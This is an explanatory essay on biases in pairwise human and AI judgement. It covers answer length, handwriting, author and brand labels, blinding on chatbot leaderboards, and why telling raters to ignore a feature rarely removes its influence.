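Researchers can easily produce many versions of an answer with AI. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) used GPT-4, a leading AI model at the time, to write answers to 40 general questions. Some answers were correct, and others contained deliberate factual, spelling or grammatical errors. Each type came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. The researchers checked the answers and edited them where needed.

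In Wu and Aji's study, 377 crowd workers compared pairs of answers side by side and chose the better one or declared a tie. Twenty people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, whom Wu and Aji call experts, did the same for a sample of 200 comparisons. The table converts the Elo ratings into the expected share of wins for a correct 100-word answer against each flawed one, counting a tie as half a win.

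| Flaw in the other answer | Correct answer wins, crowd workers | Correct answer wins, experts |
|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 52% | 54% |
| Several minor factual errors | 58% | 69% |
| Several major factual errors | 59% | 83% |
| Spelling mistakes | 57% | 53% |
| Grammatical mistakes | 61% | 58% |
| Correct, but half as long | 67% | 68% |

The crowd workers penalised short answers most, and penalised major factual errors about as much as bad grammar. Some of these errors were obvious, such as a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee a day for stress. The experts penalised major errors far more than bad grammar, but they also penalised short answers. The experts' figures are less precise because each type of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons.

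The crowd workers probably missed many of the errors in the answers, or didn't check for them, so this doesn't show that they knowingly preferred style to accuracy. When Wu and Aji asked them specifically which answer was more accurate, they still rated short answers with major errors almost level with correct short ones. The interface let them submit a choice after only 20 seconds.

The experiment also controlled content less strictly than the copied exam scripts did. GPT-4 wrote a separate answer for each condition, and Wu and Aji's examples differ in their advice as well as in the kinds of mistakes they contain. A 50-word answer can also hold less information than a 100-word one. Wu and Aji note that the scoring criteria included the level of detail, so raters had a legitimate reason to prefer longer answers.

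### Why a preference for longer answers may not be a bias

The more recent *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) used more careful raters. Trained annotators compared 2,205 pairs of AI responses in seven languages. They checked facts when needed, gave written reasons for their choices and spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair. On average, they chose the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons.

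Annotators' preference for the longer response in 60.2% of pairs doesn't by itself show whether length biased them. Annotators who ignored length would produce the same result if the longer response really was better in 60.2% of pairs. If it was better in 70%, the figure could mean that annotators undervalued long responses. Mikhailov and colleagues note that length and content vary together in their data, so they can't isolate an effect of length.

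Accuracy probably decided few of these choices. Annotators judged the two responses equally truthful in 72.4% of pairs, but equally good overall in only 13.8%. In most pairs, therefore, something else decided the choice, perhaps useful detail, clearer writing or length, but we can't tell which from the choices alone.

Style control is a statistical method for separating length from quality. An experimenter can separate them more directly by making a text longer without adding anything useful.

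### Peer reviews padded with repetition

For *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) took ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and padded them from an average of 268 words to 755. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract, turned the review form's headings into introductory sentences, and wrote out the text of its multiple-choice questions.

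The researchers then randomly assigned 458 people to rate either the original or the padded version of one review. All had reviewed for the conference or supervised its reviewers, but none had handled the paper under review. On a scale from 1 to 7, the original reviews averaged 3.73 and the padded ones 4.29. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.0001).

If we pick one rater of the padded version and one rater of the original at random, the padded version has the higher score 64% of the time, counting ties as half. A pairwise win rate of 64% would correspond to an advantage of about 0.58 logits, but nobody in the experiment compared the two versions. A rater who saw them side by side would notice that the padding only added repetition, and might well prefer the original. The result is a better guide to comparisons between two different reviews, where padding is harder to spot.

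Evaluators also rated four specific qualities, on a five-point scale:

| Quality | Gain from padding |
|---|---|
| Covers all the required aspects | 0.83 |
| Gives constructive feedback | 0.37 |
| Supports its evaluations | 0.31 |
| Understands the paper | 0.25 |

Padding raised ratings of coverage the most, and coverage is easy to confuse with length. Ratings of understanding rose too, even though copying out the abstract doesn't show that a reviewer understood the paper. Padding raised overall scores by 0.39 points among people who supervised reviewers and by 0.58 among ordinary reviewers, but these estimates are too imprecise to show that seniority reduced the effect.

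This experiment is the strongest evidence here that length itself can affect judgements, because the evaluators were experts, they were assigned at random and the added text was deliberately useless. Its main weakness is that the evaluators were volunteers and nothing depended on their ratings. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that people might take more care if their ratings had consequences.

### Ease of reading

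Examiners can't give credit for an answer they can't read. This is partly a loss of information rather than prejudice. Several of Chambers and Cunningham's examiners described the problem, including one who could only guess that a word was "hamstrings". Difficult writing may also take up attention that examiners need for the content. Chambers and Cunningham cite Black and colleagues (2011), who found that markers agreed less when answers contained crossings-out or ran outside the space provided, even on fairly simple questions.

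Typed essays usually score lower than handwritten copies of the same text, so ease of reading can't be the whole explanation. Lestari (2024), in *Does typing or handwriting exam responses make any difference?*, reviewed 47 studies of the two formats. Among those in which markers scored both versions of the same essays, seven generally found an advantage for handwriting and two found no meaningful difference. One of the seven, Brown (2003), found that this advantage was largest for essays with the least legible handwriting.

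Typed essays may score lower than handwritten ones partly because typing makes spelling and punctuation mistakes easier to see, while poor handwriting hides them. Markers also expected more polish from typed work, and typed essays look shorter than handwritten ones with the same words. Powers and colleagues (1994) reduced the gap in scores by changing the spacing and font so that typed essays looked about as long as handwritten ones, but Russell and Tao (2004) tried this without success.

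The padded reviews are also hard to explain by ease of reading. They took longer to read and repeated themselves, yet they scored higher.

### Appearance as a sign of care

Raters may also treat appearance as evidence about the writer. In a study by Crisp (2013), cited by Chambers and Cunningham, teachers marking coursework sometimes noted messy presentation, which they seemed to take as a sign that the student didn't care about the work. Raters may likewise assume that a student who left an answer blank didn't try, or that a reviewer who wrote a long review worked hard.

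The same feature can count for or against the writer. Some markers in the studies Lestari reviewed valued crossings-out as a sign that the student had revised the essay. If some examiners read a crossing-out as carelessness and others as effort, the two reactions could cancel out. That might explain why Chambers and Cunningham found almost no average effect of crossings-out but a large spread between scripts. With ten scripts, though, the spread may also be due to chance.

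If careful students usually give better answers, neat handwriting is a real clue to quality. But raters can judge the answer itself, and relying on neatness penalises students who know the subject but have bad handwriting.

### Judging what is visible at once

A rater can see blanks, messy handwriting and length before reading a word, but has to read the item, and perhaps do research, to find a factual error. Raters who want to save effort can therefore judge by what they see first. Curcin and colleagues (2019), in a review of comparative judgement cited by Chambers and Cunningham, suggest that some judges of English exams used missing answers as a quick way to tell scripts apart.

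Graham and colleagues recount that in 1929 Sheppard described three ways a marker might react to poor handwriting or spelling. The marker might stop reading partway and give a low grade, give the grade the student seemed to deserve without reading the paper, or read it all but think less of it. Only the first two save effort, while in the third, appearance affects the grade even after a full reading.

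These possibilities call for different remedies. Giving raters more time, or paying them to check facts, should help if they rely on appearance to save effort. Neither would do much for a rater who reads every word and still takes neatness as a sign of ability. An experimenter could test this by randomly varying how long raters must spend on each pair and checking whether appearance has less effect when they spend longer. None of the experiments described here did this.

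## What happens when raters know or guess who made an item?

Knowing who made an item can greatly change how people judge it. When reviewers of a finance paper saw only the name of its little-known author, 65% recommended rejecting it, compared with 23% when they saw only the name of its other author, a Nobel laureate. But the source doesn't always matter this much. Americans who debated with a chatbot changed their minds by similar amounts whether researchers introduced it as American or Chinese.

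### Hidden, true and false labels

Researchers measure the effect of a source cue by keeping the items the same and changing what they tell raters about who made them. They tell one group nothing, another the true source, and a third a false source, often by swapping the labels on a pair.

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, did all three. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells the same trivial story in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style. Then 556 people each compared five pairs and chose the passage that better matched the style.

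| Labels | Chose GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| True | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% |

Telling people who really wrote each passage lowered GPT-4's share by 7.5 percentage points. This figure matters when deciding whether to show names, but it doesn't fully isolate the label's effect. Readers who know that Queneau wrote a passage might look harder and find a real joke they would otherwise have missed.

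Swapping the labels is a stronger test because both groups see the same two passages and the same two labels, and only the pairing differs. GPT-4's passages won 13.7 percentage points more often when labelled as Queneau's than when labelled as GPT-4's, and the passages themselves can't explain that difference.

The figures also let us separate the label's effect from the writing's. Suppose GPT-4's passages have an advantage of q logits and the human label is worth b logits. With true labels, GPT-4's net advantage is q − b, and its 47.8% win rate puts that at −0.09. With swapped labels, the net advantage is q + b, and the 61.5% win rate puts that at 0.47. So q is 0.19 and b is 0.28. GPT-4 should then win 54.7% of the time without labels, close to the actual 55.3%. On average, the human label worked much like a fixed bonus for whichever passage carried it. That bonus was about half as large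 as the first gum's advantage among Hunt's chewers who didn't see the brands.

Some of this bias may come from Queneau's fame, because the labels named him and GPT-4. Haverals and Martin found a similar bias with the plainer labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", but they tested those only on AI judges.

### Beer and cola

Allison and Uhl (1964) concluded that beer drinkers could not tell major brands apart without labels, and that the labels influenced their evaluations. In *Allison and Uhl Revisited*, Uhl and Mauser (1979) argued that the earlier study had used too few kinds of beer and should have had people compare beers directly.

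In one study, 240 students in British Columbia each received six pairs of beers drawn from nine brands. Three pairs carried brand names and three carried only number codes. The students believed the coded beers were new products. For each pair, they said which beer they preferred and which had more of each of eight characteristics.

Brand names significantly changed judgements of how strong, light, heavy-bodied and filling the beers were, but not of bitterness, aftertaste, carbonation or smoothness. Uhl and Mauser connect this with a common belief that American beers are lighter and weaker than Canadian ones. If they are right, how much a brand affects each criterion depends on what people believe about the brand.

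The students' overall preferences did not change significantly, and Uhl and Mauser conclude that people like the same beers with or without labels. The evidence for this is weak, because only about 16 people judged a typical pair in each condition and the test required significance at the 1% level, which they say the result for preference came close to reaching. The labelled and unlabelled Thurstone scales also differed much more for preference than for most taste characteristics. Labels may well have changed preferences by an amount the main test was too weak to detect.

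*Probably not the best lager in the world*, a later experiment with three lagers, supports the older view. Young drinkers tasted the beers blind, then again with the bottles in view. They seemed unable to identify their favourite in the blind tasting, and seeing the brands changed their evaluations.

The effect of a name is clearest when the products are identical. Live Science's *Cola Wars Fought in the Brain* describes a study of 67 volunteers at Baylor College of Medicine, who split evenly between Coke and Pepsi when they didn't know which was which. When two cups held the same drink and the researchers told the volunteers that one of them was Coke, they chose that cup about 75% of the time, an advantage of 1.1 logits for the name.

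### Did the letter M help Pepsi?

Even when brand names are hidden, the labels that replace them can still bias a test if raters like one label more than another. In the Pepsi Challenge, an advertising campaign built on blind tastings, people preferred Pepsi to Coke. According to a passage quoted in the blog post *Michael is a Great Name* (2013), the Pepsi cups were marked M and the Coke cups Q. Coca-Cola then ran a test with Coke in both cups, and people again preferred the one marked M.

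This account is second-hand, and Coca-Cola had an interest in the result. Better evidence comes from a 1983 experiment by Woolfolk, Castellan and Brooks, whose abstract appears in *The taste test and confounding variables*. Sixty people tasted the same cola from two cups, one marked L and the other S, and overwhelmingly said S tasted better. The researchers advised against using any labels in cola tests, even letters.

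Letters can sway tasters, but probably less when the drinks differ, so this doesn't prove that M gave Pepsi its lead. To measure the letter's effect in the real contest, the testers would have had to label Pepsi M for half the tasters and Q for the other half. Suppose Pepsi had won 60% of the time as M and 50% as Q. ThePepsi taste and the letter M would then each have been worth 0.2 logits, by the same calculation as for Queneau's passages, and Pepsi would have won 55% of the time with no letter effect.

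### A Nobel laureate and an unknown co-author

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) varied the author name that reviewers saw on a paper without lying to them. Two of the researchers, the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and the early-career economist Sabiou Inoua, had written a finance paper together at the same institute. A journal editor sent it out for review with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name on it.

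| Name on the paper | Reviews | Recommended "reject" | Recommended "accept" or "minor revision" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |

The reviewers in the table saw no author's name until they had agreed to review. This matters because a name in the invitation also affects who accepts. When the invitation named Smith, 38.5% of those who replied accepted, compared with 28.5% when it named Inoua. The people who accepted the invitation naming Inoua were also milder reviewers than those who accepted an anonymous one. Comparing only these groups would have mixed the effect of the name with differences between the reviewers.

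Comparing each named group with the group that saw no name shows that Smith's name helped and Inoua's hurt. But reviewers who see no name may still imagine an author. If they imagine someone fairly distinguished, Smith's bonus will look smaller and Inoua's penalty larger. The difference between the two named groups doesn't depend on what the reviewers in the unnamed group imagined.

The experiment used only one paper, and few authors are as prominent as Smith. The effect of a moderately well-known name is probably smaller.

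### Text labelled as human or AI

Haverals and Martin's result could be explained by raters simply scoring work higher when it is labelled human, but a label can also make people worse at telling good work from bad. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news articles from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. People had written all the comments with help from AI, but each participant saw either one of four source labels or none.

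| Label | Average logic rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| No label | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Compared with no label, the human label raised ratings of fallacious comments by almost a full point, while the AI label did not lower them. Comments without fallacies averaged 3.84 and received similar ratings under every label. Their lead over fallacious comments therefore shrank from about 1.4 points with no labels to about half a point when both had the human label.

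If two comments in a pairwise test had the same label, neither would gain an advantage from its source, but raters might still pick the worse one more often. Giving each source a fixed bonus in the ranking model wouldn't correct this.

Participants who saw either of the human-led labels also finished faster, in about 25 minutes instead of 28. They may have checked the arguments less carefully because they trusted the writer. A false label works only if raters believe it, and the effect remained when Nahar and colleagues analysed only the participants who correctly recalled their label.

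The preference for human work can reverse a result. *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content* (Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues, 2025) compared human and AI answers to popular questions. People favoured the AI answers until they knew the source of each answer.

### Chatbots under another name

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each completed three tasks with one of six chatbot models. An introductory page described either the model they were using or a better or worse one, giving its name, release year and capability scores.

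Before using the model, people rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 when the page describing it oversold it and 4.79 when the page undersold it. The gap narrowed with use but did not close. The quality of the work people produced depended on which model they used, but the description had no significant effect on it.

A more impressive name can also make people expect more of a chatbot. People's impressions of oversold models fell as they used them, and their impressions of undersold models rose. These changes were strongly related to whether the model had met their expectations, and hardly at all to the quality of their finished work. Someone who tries two equally good chatbots might therefore be disappointed by the famous one and pleased by the obscure one.

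*Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) provides weaker evidence in the same direction as the initial ratings. Participants chose between two versions of a chatbot, one rated five stars for performance and the other three, though both ran on the same model. Among the 173 people who also saw energy ratings, those who chose the three-star version rated its quality lower (median 5.00) than those who chose the five-star version rated theirs (median 5.33). Because people chose their own version, the two groups may have differed in other ways.

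A label can also change what people think of a maker without changing how they respond to its work. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 Americans debate with a chatbot that argued against their views. Half believed that an American company had made it, and half believed that a Chinese company had. Before the debate, those who thought the chatbot was Chinese trusted its intentions less than the others did, but trusted its competence as much. The chatbot changed both groups' minds by about the same amount. Perhaps the source mattered less once people had arguments to consider. However, the researchers measured persuasion, and asking people directly which chatbot argued better might have produced a different result.

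None of these experiments asked people to vote between two chatbot answers with the names hidden, shown and swapped. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) did this with AI judges, and false names produced the largest shifts. In one comparison, Claude's score fell from 60% under its own name to 18% under Gemini's. We can't infer from this how large the effect would be in people. In Haverals and Martin's study, AI judges responded to labels more strongly than people did.

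### A clue to quality or a changed judgement?

One of the two main explanations for why names affect judgements is that people use the name as evidence of quality. A reviewer can't check every step of a paper in an afternoon, and a Nobel laureate's paper may be more likely to be sound. On this account, the name should matter most when quality is hard to observe.

In one exercise from Haverals and Martin's study, Queneau's passage avoided the letter "e" entirely, while GPT-4's used it nine times. GPT-4's passage did no better when it was labelled as Queneau's, winning 6 of 33 choices, compared with 12 of 31 under its true label. The numbers are small, but people apparently relied less on the name when they could check for themselves whether a passage avoided the letter.

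The other explanation is that a name changes the experience of the item or the standard people apply to it. In a study of 388 pub customers, described in Live Science's *Good Beer Not Just a Matter of Taste*, Leonard Lee and colleagues served an ordinary beer and the same beer with a few drops of balsamic vinegar. Association for Psychological Science's *strange brew* explains that if people simply counted vinegar as a fault, learning about it should lower their opinion equally before or after tasting. The results suggest that learning about it beforehand lowered their opinion more, as if the knowledge had changed the taste. People may also be reluctant to revise an opinion they have already formed, which would produce the same pattern.

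In Haverals and Martin's study, AI judges had to explain their choices, and some of the explanations show the judges changing their standards with the author label. In the Cockney exercise, judges praised Queneau's heavy phonetic spelling as committed when it carried his name, and called it nearly incomprehensible when it was labelled as AI-written. When a judge discussed vocabulary or obedience to the rules under both sets of labels, its argument favoured a different text under each set about three times in ten. The judges wrote these explanations after choosing, so the explanations may justify the choices without showing what caused them.

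Reviewers of the Smith and Inoua paper also rated it higher under Smith's name on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the figures and tables were appropriate. Reviewers can see the tables for themselves, so they have little need to infer this from the author's reputation. Huber and colleagues compare the result to the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises ratings of everything else. Inference from reputation and the halo effect probably both contribute to the higher ratings.

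### Why a useful clue can still distort a ranking

Suppose a reviewer scores papers out of 10, and an author's papers average 7. The reviewer reads a new one and thinks it deserves 5. If this reading and the author's record are equally uncertain guides to the paper's quality, the best guess is halfway between them, at 6. This is a sensible way to reason when deciding what to read.

Pooling scores gives the author's reputation too much weight if each reviewer has already adjusted for it. Suppose the author's record suggests a score of 7, and ten reviewers read the paper independently and form impressions that average 5. Together, ten readings are much better evidence than the record, so if the record counts as much as one reading, the best estimate is (7 + 10 × 5)/11, or about 5.2. But if each reviewer has already moved halfway towards 7, their scores will average 6.

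People who use a ranking can take a maker's reputation into account themselves, but they can't easily remove its influence once it has affected the raters' judgements. If raters favour makers with good reputations, the ranking will also tend to confirm those reputations, even after the quality of the work has changed.

Raters who are asked to judge only what is in front of them make an error if they use the source, even if the source does predict quality. They should consider the source only when the criterion makes it relevant, as when Carterette and colleagues instructed raters to consider how much to trust a website.

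### What blinding removes

Blinding means hiding an item's source from raters. The chatbot leaderboard LMArena hides the names of both models until a visitor has voted, and counts only votes cast before it reveals the names. This prevents a displayed name from affecting the vote, but visitors may still guess which model wrote a response.

Raters can find clues to who made an item in its fonts, page layout and the maker's favourite phrases. People comparing search results, for example, may recognise a search engine by its design. A reviewer can often find the author of an anonymous paper by searching for its title, so Huber and colleagues kept their paper off the internet and did not present it until they had collected the reviews.

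Sometimes the comparison procedure gives raters clues about who made an item. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard where users compare two anonymous answers, one of which comes from the chatbot they were already talking to. They may recognise its style. Scale AI adds a term to its ranking model for any advantage or disadvantage this brings, but the term is an average and can't show which users recognised the chatbot.

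Hiding names may also remove little of a preference for one source. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI judges ranked answers to 200 medical questions. They favoured their own model's answers by about 1.24 places when the names were hidden and 1.15 when they were visible. The judges may have recognised their own style, or liked it without recognising it. The same could happen with people, and blinding can't prevent a rater from liking a style.

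Giving all answers the same formatting could make their source harder to recognise, though it may also make some answers harder to follow.

Hiding an item's source can draw raters' attention to style. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers of research summaries who didn't know the source looked for stylistic signs of AI, while those who knew it paid more attention to the substance. Haverals and Martin avoided prompting this search by never mentioning AI to their unlabelled group.

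### Testing whether raters could guess

Researchers can ask raters who they think made each item, but should wait until the raters have made their choices so that the question doesn't start them guessing. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), participants rated and ranked anonymous responses to people seeking advice, and only at the end marked the ones they thought an AI had written.

If 100 raters each see one pair, know which two companies are involved, and guess which company made which answer, chance alone will usually produce between 40 and 60 correct guesses. A higher number suggests that blinding failed, but it can also occur when raters guess from quality. Suppose company X's answers win 70% of the time, and raters assume that X makes the better chatbot. If they can't recognise either answer but attribute the one they preferred to X, they will be right 70% of the time. Researchers can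 separate the two explanations by looking at raters who preferred the other company's answer. Those who guess from quality will name the wrong company, while those who recognise X's style will still name the right one.

A link between raters' guesses about who made an item and their choices is hard to interpret. In *LLM or Human?*, readers gave higher ratings for clarity and concision to summaries they believed a person had written. They may have favoured summaries that seemed human, or they may have assumed that clear and concise summaries were written by people.

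Researchers could also give the identification task to a separate group. *Assessing the Bias of Preference, Detection, and Identification Measures of Discrimination Ability* compares asking people which of two products they prefer, which one is Brand X, and whether the two are the same. Each question has its own biases, so people who fail to name the brand may still have noticed a difference.

Raters' guesses about who made an item can affect their choices even when those guesses are wrong. If every rater thinks a polished human essay came from an AI, the essay may suffer the same penalty as if it had been falsely labelled as AI-written. If every rater also correctly identifies a real AI essay, their average accuracy across the two essays is 50%, the same as for random guessing. Researchers therefore need to record what raters believe about each item, as well as how often they are right.

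## Why is it not enough to tell raters to ignore a feature?

Blinding can hide a name but not handwriting, length or style, because raters have to see the item itself. The easiest alternative is to tell raters to disregard the feature. That works only if people can tell when a feature is influencing them and can then correct for it. In experiments that began in the 1970s, people often failed at both, although critics dispute what the most famous of these experiments shows.

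### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe two surveys of passers-by meant to test whether a garment's smell affects people's opinion of it. That test failed, but they noticed that people favoured garments further to the right. In one survey, 378 people judged four different nightgowns. In the other, 52 people compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality.

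In *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani report that participants chose the four pairs, from left to right, 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the time. If position made no difference, a split this uneven would occur only about 1.4% of the time. But the sample was small, so the rightmost pair's true share could be anywhere from about 27% to 54%.

Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

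Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a choice often don't observe what caused it, and report a plausible cause instead. Someone might say they chose a pair of stockings for its quality, because being on the right isn't a plausible reason to choose it. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who had only read a description of an experiment named much the same influences as the participants did, so taking part seemed to give no inside knowledge.

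People also reported plausible influences that had no effect. When a power saw ran in the hall during a film, 55% of the viewers said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings, but their ratings were no lower than those of people who had watched in quiet.

Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues later retested the preference for the rightmost item in *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, with results that Nakajima and colleagues call mixed. Another team found the preference among shoppers choosing athletic socks, but only when they were short of time. Shoppers in Californian supermarkets favoured the middle of the shelf.

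### Did the shoppers misreport their reasons?

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that the shoppers may have described their reasons correctly. People generally looked at the stockings one at a time, from left to right. Suppose they preferred each new pair if its quality was no worse than the last pair's. Because the stockings were identical, this rule would lead them to the rightmost pair, and they would be right to say that they judged quality. Position would matter only because it set the order in which they looked. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the one seen on Thursday. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced the choice.

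If shoppers had followed this rule strictly, they would all have chosen the rightmost pair, but only 40% did. A looser version fits better, in which shoppers compare each new pair with their current favourite and pick between the two at random because they see no difference. They would then choose the last pair half the time, the third a quarter of the time, and each of the first two an eighth of the time. With only 52 shoppers, chance could easily explain the gap between these shares and the actual ones. The result therefore doesn't require any preference for the right-hand side, or even for later items.

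In a pairwise judgement, a rater following the strict rule always chooses the second of two equal items, while a rater following the looser rule chooses each half the time. So we can't use the stockings study to predict how large the position effect will be between two essays.

*Degraded conditions* (Antony, 2014), a philosopher's commentary on Newell and Shanks, raises a different objection. The stockings were identical, so people had no good reason to choose one pair over another, and any reason they gave was bound to be wrong. Antony compares this to testing colour vision in poor light. People may report their reasons accurately when they have some. Another philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. On this view, people who overlook a cause may still be right about how they decided.

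The denials are also open to doubt. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that people might have denied the influence of position to avoid looking silly. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, objected more broadly that the data don't hold up once we allow for demand characteristics, cues that lead people to give the answers they think an experimenter expects. Sher and Winkielman (2014), however, reply that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences.

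The critics make a good case that the stockings study doesn't show that people are blind to their own reasoning. Even if they are right, telling raters to ignore position is no more likely to work. Shoppers who take the later pair whenever it seems no worse can sincerely follow that instruction and still choose the rightmost pair. Antony's degraded conditions are also common in pairwise judgement, because raters often have to choose between items they can hardly tell apart.

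### The lecturer's appearance and accent

In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) gave people plenty of information to judge by. They showed 118 students a seven-minute interview with a Belgian lecturer who spoke English with a fairly strong accent. In one version he was warm and said he enjoyed class discussion. In the other he was cold and said he gave weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading.

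Students who saw the warm version liked him much more than those who saw the cold version (5.48 against 3.18 on an eight-point scale). Most of the first group also found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most of the second group found them irritating. About half of the first group found his accent appealing, but the overwhelming majority of the second group found it irritating.

The instructor might have smiled more in the warm interview. To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed both interviews without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in each. These students couldn't hear his accent, which may have been milder in the warm interview, so the evidence of bias is weaker for his accent than for his appearance.

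The researchers asked 34 of the original students whether liking or disliking the lecturer had affected their other ratings, and most said it had not. They asked another 56 whether his appearance, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version said these traits had made them like him less, while those who had seen the warm version thought they had made no difference. If the traits really were irritating, the first group could have been partly right, but then the second group was wrong. Most students still denied that their liking had influenced their ratings when the researchers questioned them further.

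These students were already answering narrow questions, such as how appealing the lecturer's appearance was, and they could see him for themselves. Evidently, a general impression can affect the answer even when the question is about a specific property. Reviewers in Huber and colleagues' experiment likewise gave a paper's tables higher marks when the paper carried a Nobel laureate's name.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded, with blind review in mind, that even honest people's assurances that they can judge independently deserve suspicion. But they also thought that people who knew about order and halo effects would correct for them, and that the effects would then disappear. Wilson's later work gives reasons to doubt this.

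### What a rater must know to correct a judgement

In 1994 Wilson and Nancy Brekke used the term "mental contamination" for unconscious or uncontrollable thinking that leads to a judgement people don't want to make. A 2002 chapter, *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem*, gives the example of a lawyer who interviews a Black candidate, thinks he is arrogant and argues against hiring him. She wonders whether his race affected her impression, but she can't find out by examining the impression because she can't observe how it formed.

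*A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) restates the conditions that Wilson and Brekke thought people must meet to avoid a biased judgement. They must be aware of the bias, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their answer to adjust it. An instruction to ignore a feature gives raters a motive and tells them what to watch for, but it doesn't tell them the direction or size of the bias, or give them more control over their answer.

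Raters who have been told to ignore length know that it can sway people, but not whether it swayed them on a given pair. If they prefer the longer essay, they can usually find something in it to justify the choice. They may also correct for a bias they don't have. The film viewers who wrongly blamed the power saw for lowering their ratings would have made those ratings less accurate by raising them.

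Some raters lack the motivation to follow the instruction, either because they think it is wrong or because they are in a hurry. An examiner who regards a messy script as a sign of muddled thinking, for example, may see no reason to disregard the mess. Explaining the reason for the instruction might persuade that examiner, but not a rater who is in a hurry.

People can't easily guess which way position sways them. Nakajima and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which each person wore a blood-pressure cuff on one arm, so that they would take goods from a shelf with the other hand without realising that this was the cuff's purpose. People using their right hand took the rightmost item 62% of the time, and people using their left hand took the leftmost 63% of the time. They weren't judging quality, but the experiment shows how a detail that nobody thinks about can reverse a position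 effect. Raters who try to correct for position but guess the direction wrongly will make their bias worse.

Even with all the annotators' choices available, *PRIMEAPE* couldn't determine how much of their preference for longer responses was bias. An annotator working through the same pairs one by one is no better able to know how many choices to reverse.

**Control.** Someone estimating a number can add or subtract a little. A rater choosing between two items can only keep the choice or switch it. Suppose a rater has a bias of 0.5 logits towards the left item, and knows it. To cancel the bias, the rater has to switch some choices from left to right, but the proportion depends on how good the items are:

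| True lead of the left item | Left wins, with the bias | Left wins, without it | Left choices to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 logits | 18% | 12% | about 1 in 3 |
| 0 logits | 62% | 50% | about 1 in 5 |
| 2 logits | 92% | 88% | about 1 in 21 |

A rater can't know how often to switch without knowing the true lead, which the comparison is supposed to measure.

### Correcting too much, or in the wrong direction

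People who try to correct a bias can end up with the opposite one. Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010) quotes a survey of such cases from Wilson and Brekke's paper. When something has made people think about kindness, they usually rate a person they read about as kinder than they otherwise would. But when they realise that the thought came to mind for an arbitrary reason, they often rate the person as less kind than they would have without it. The results of two experiments on product evaluations in Meyers-Levy (1997) also fit the view that people overcorrect when they regard an influence as inappropriate.

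If the rater with the 0.5-logit bias to the left overestimated it and adjusted by a full logit, they would choose the left of two equal items 38% of the time instead of 62%, which is just as far from even. Annotators told not to reward length might start to penalise answers that need to be long.

Context can push a rater's judgement away from it before the rater makes any correction. For example, a mediocre essay may look worse after an excellent one, and a rater who notices this has to correct upwards. In *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, Petty and Wegener (1993) questioned the assumption, behind much of the earlier research, that context naturally pulls judgements towards it and that a push away is the result of correction.

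In *The Flexible Correction Model*, Wegener and Petty argued that people correct for bias according to their own "naive theories" of how they are biased. For example, raters who think long answers impress them too easily will mark those answers down, while raters who think they are too impatient with long answers will mark them up. Both groups can be following the same instruction to ignore length, and both theories may be wrong. An instruction that doesn't mention the direction of the bias could therefore make raters disagree more.

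### Experiments that warned people about a bias

Wilson and colleagues tested how motivation and warnings affect anchoring, the tendency for an arbitrary number to pull people's estimates towards it. Students estimated how many doctors the local phone book listed. Some first saw an unrelated number and said whether the true figure was higher or lower.

In one experiment, researchers offered 58 students a dinner for two for the most accurate answer, half of them on the question about doctors and the rest on a later question about varieties of rice. The arbitrary number raised estimates of the number of doctors in both groups, and the prize did not noticeably reduce this effect. But the students competing on the doctor question thought the number had affected them less than it affected other people, while the rest thought it had affected them more.

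A larger experiment with 408 students tested explicit warnings. The researchers told some students only that a number in their heads could influence their answers. They told others either that large numbers raise estimates, which was true, or that large numbers lower estimates, which was false. The most specific warning was about the ID number that the students had to copy out. Some received this warning before seeing the number and others afterwards.

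| What the researchers told students | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| No arbitrary number and no warning | 219 |
| Large numbers raise estimates | 487 |
| Your ID number may raise your estimate (before seeing it) | 539 |
| Your ID number may raise your estimate (after copying it) | 501 |
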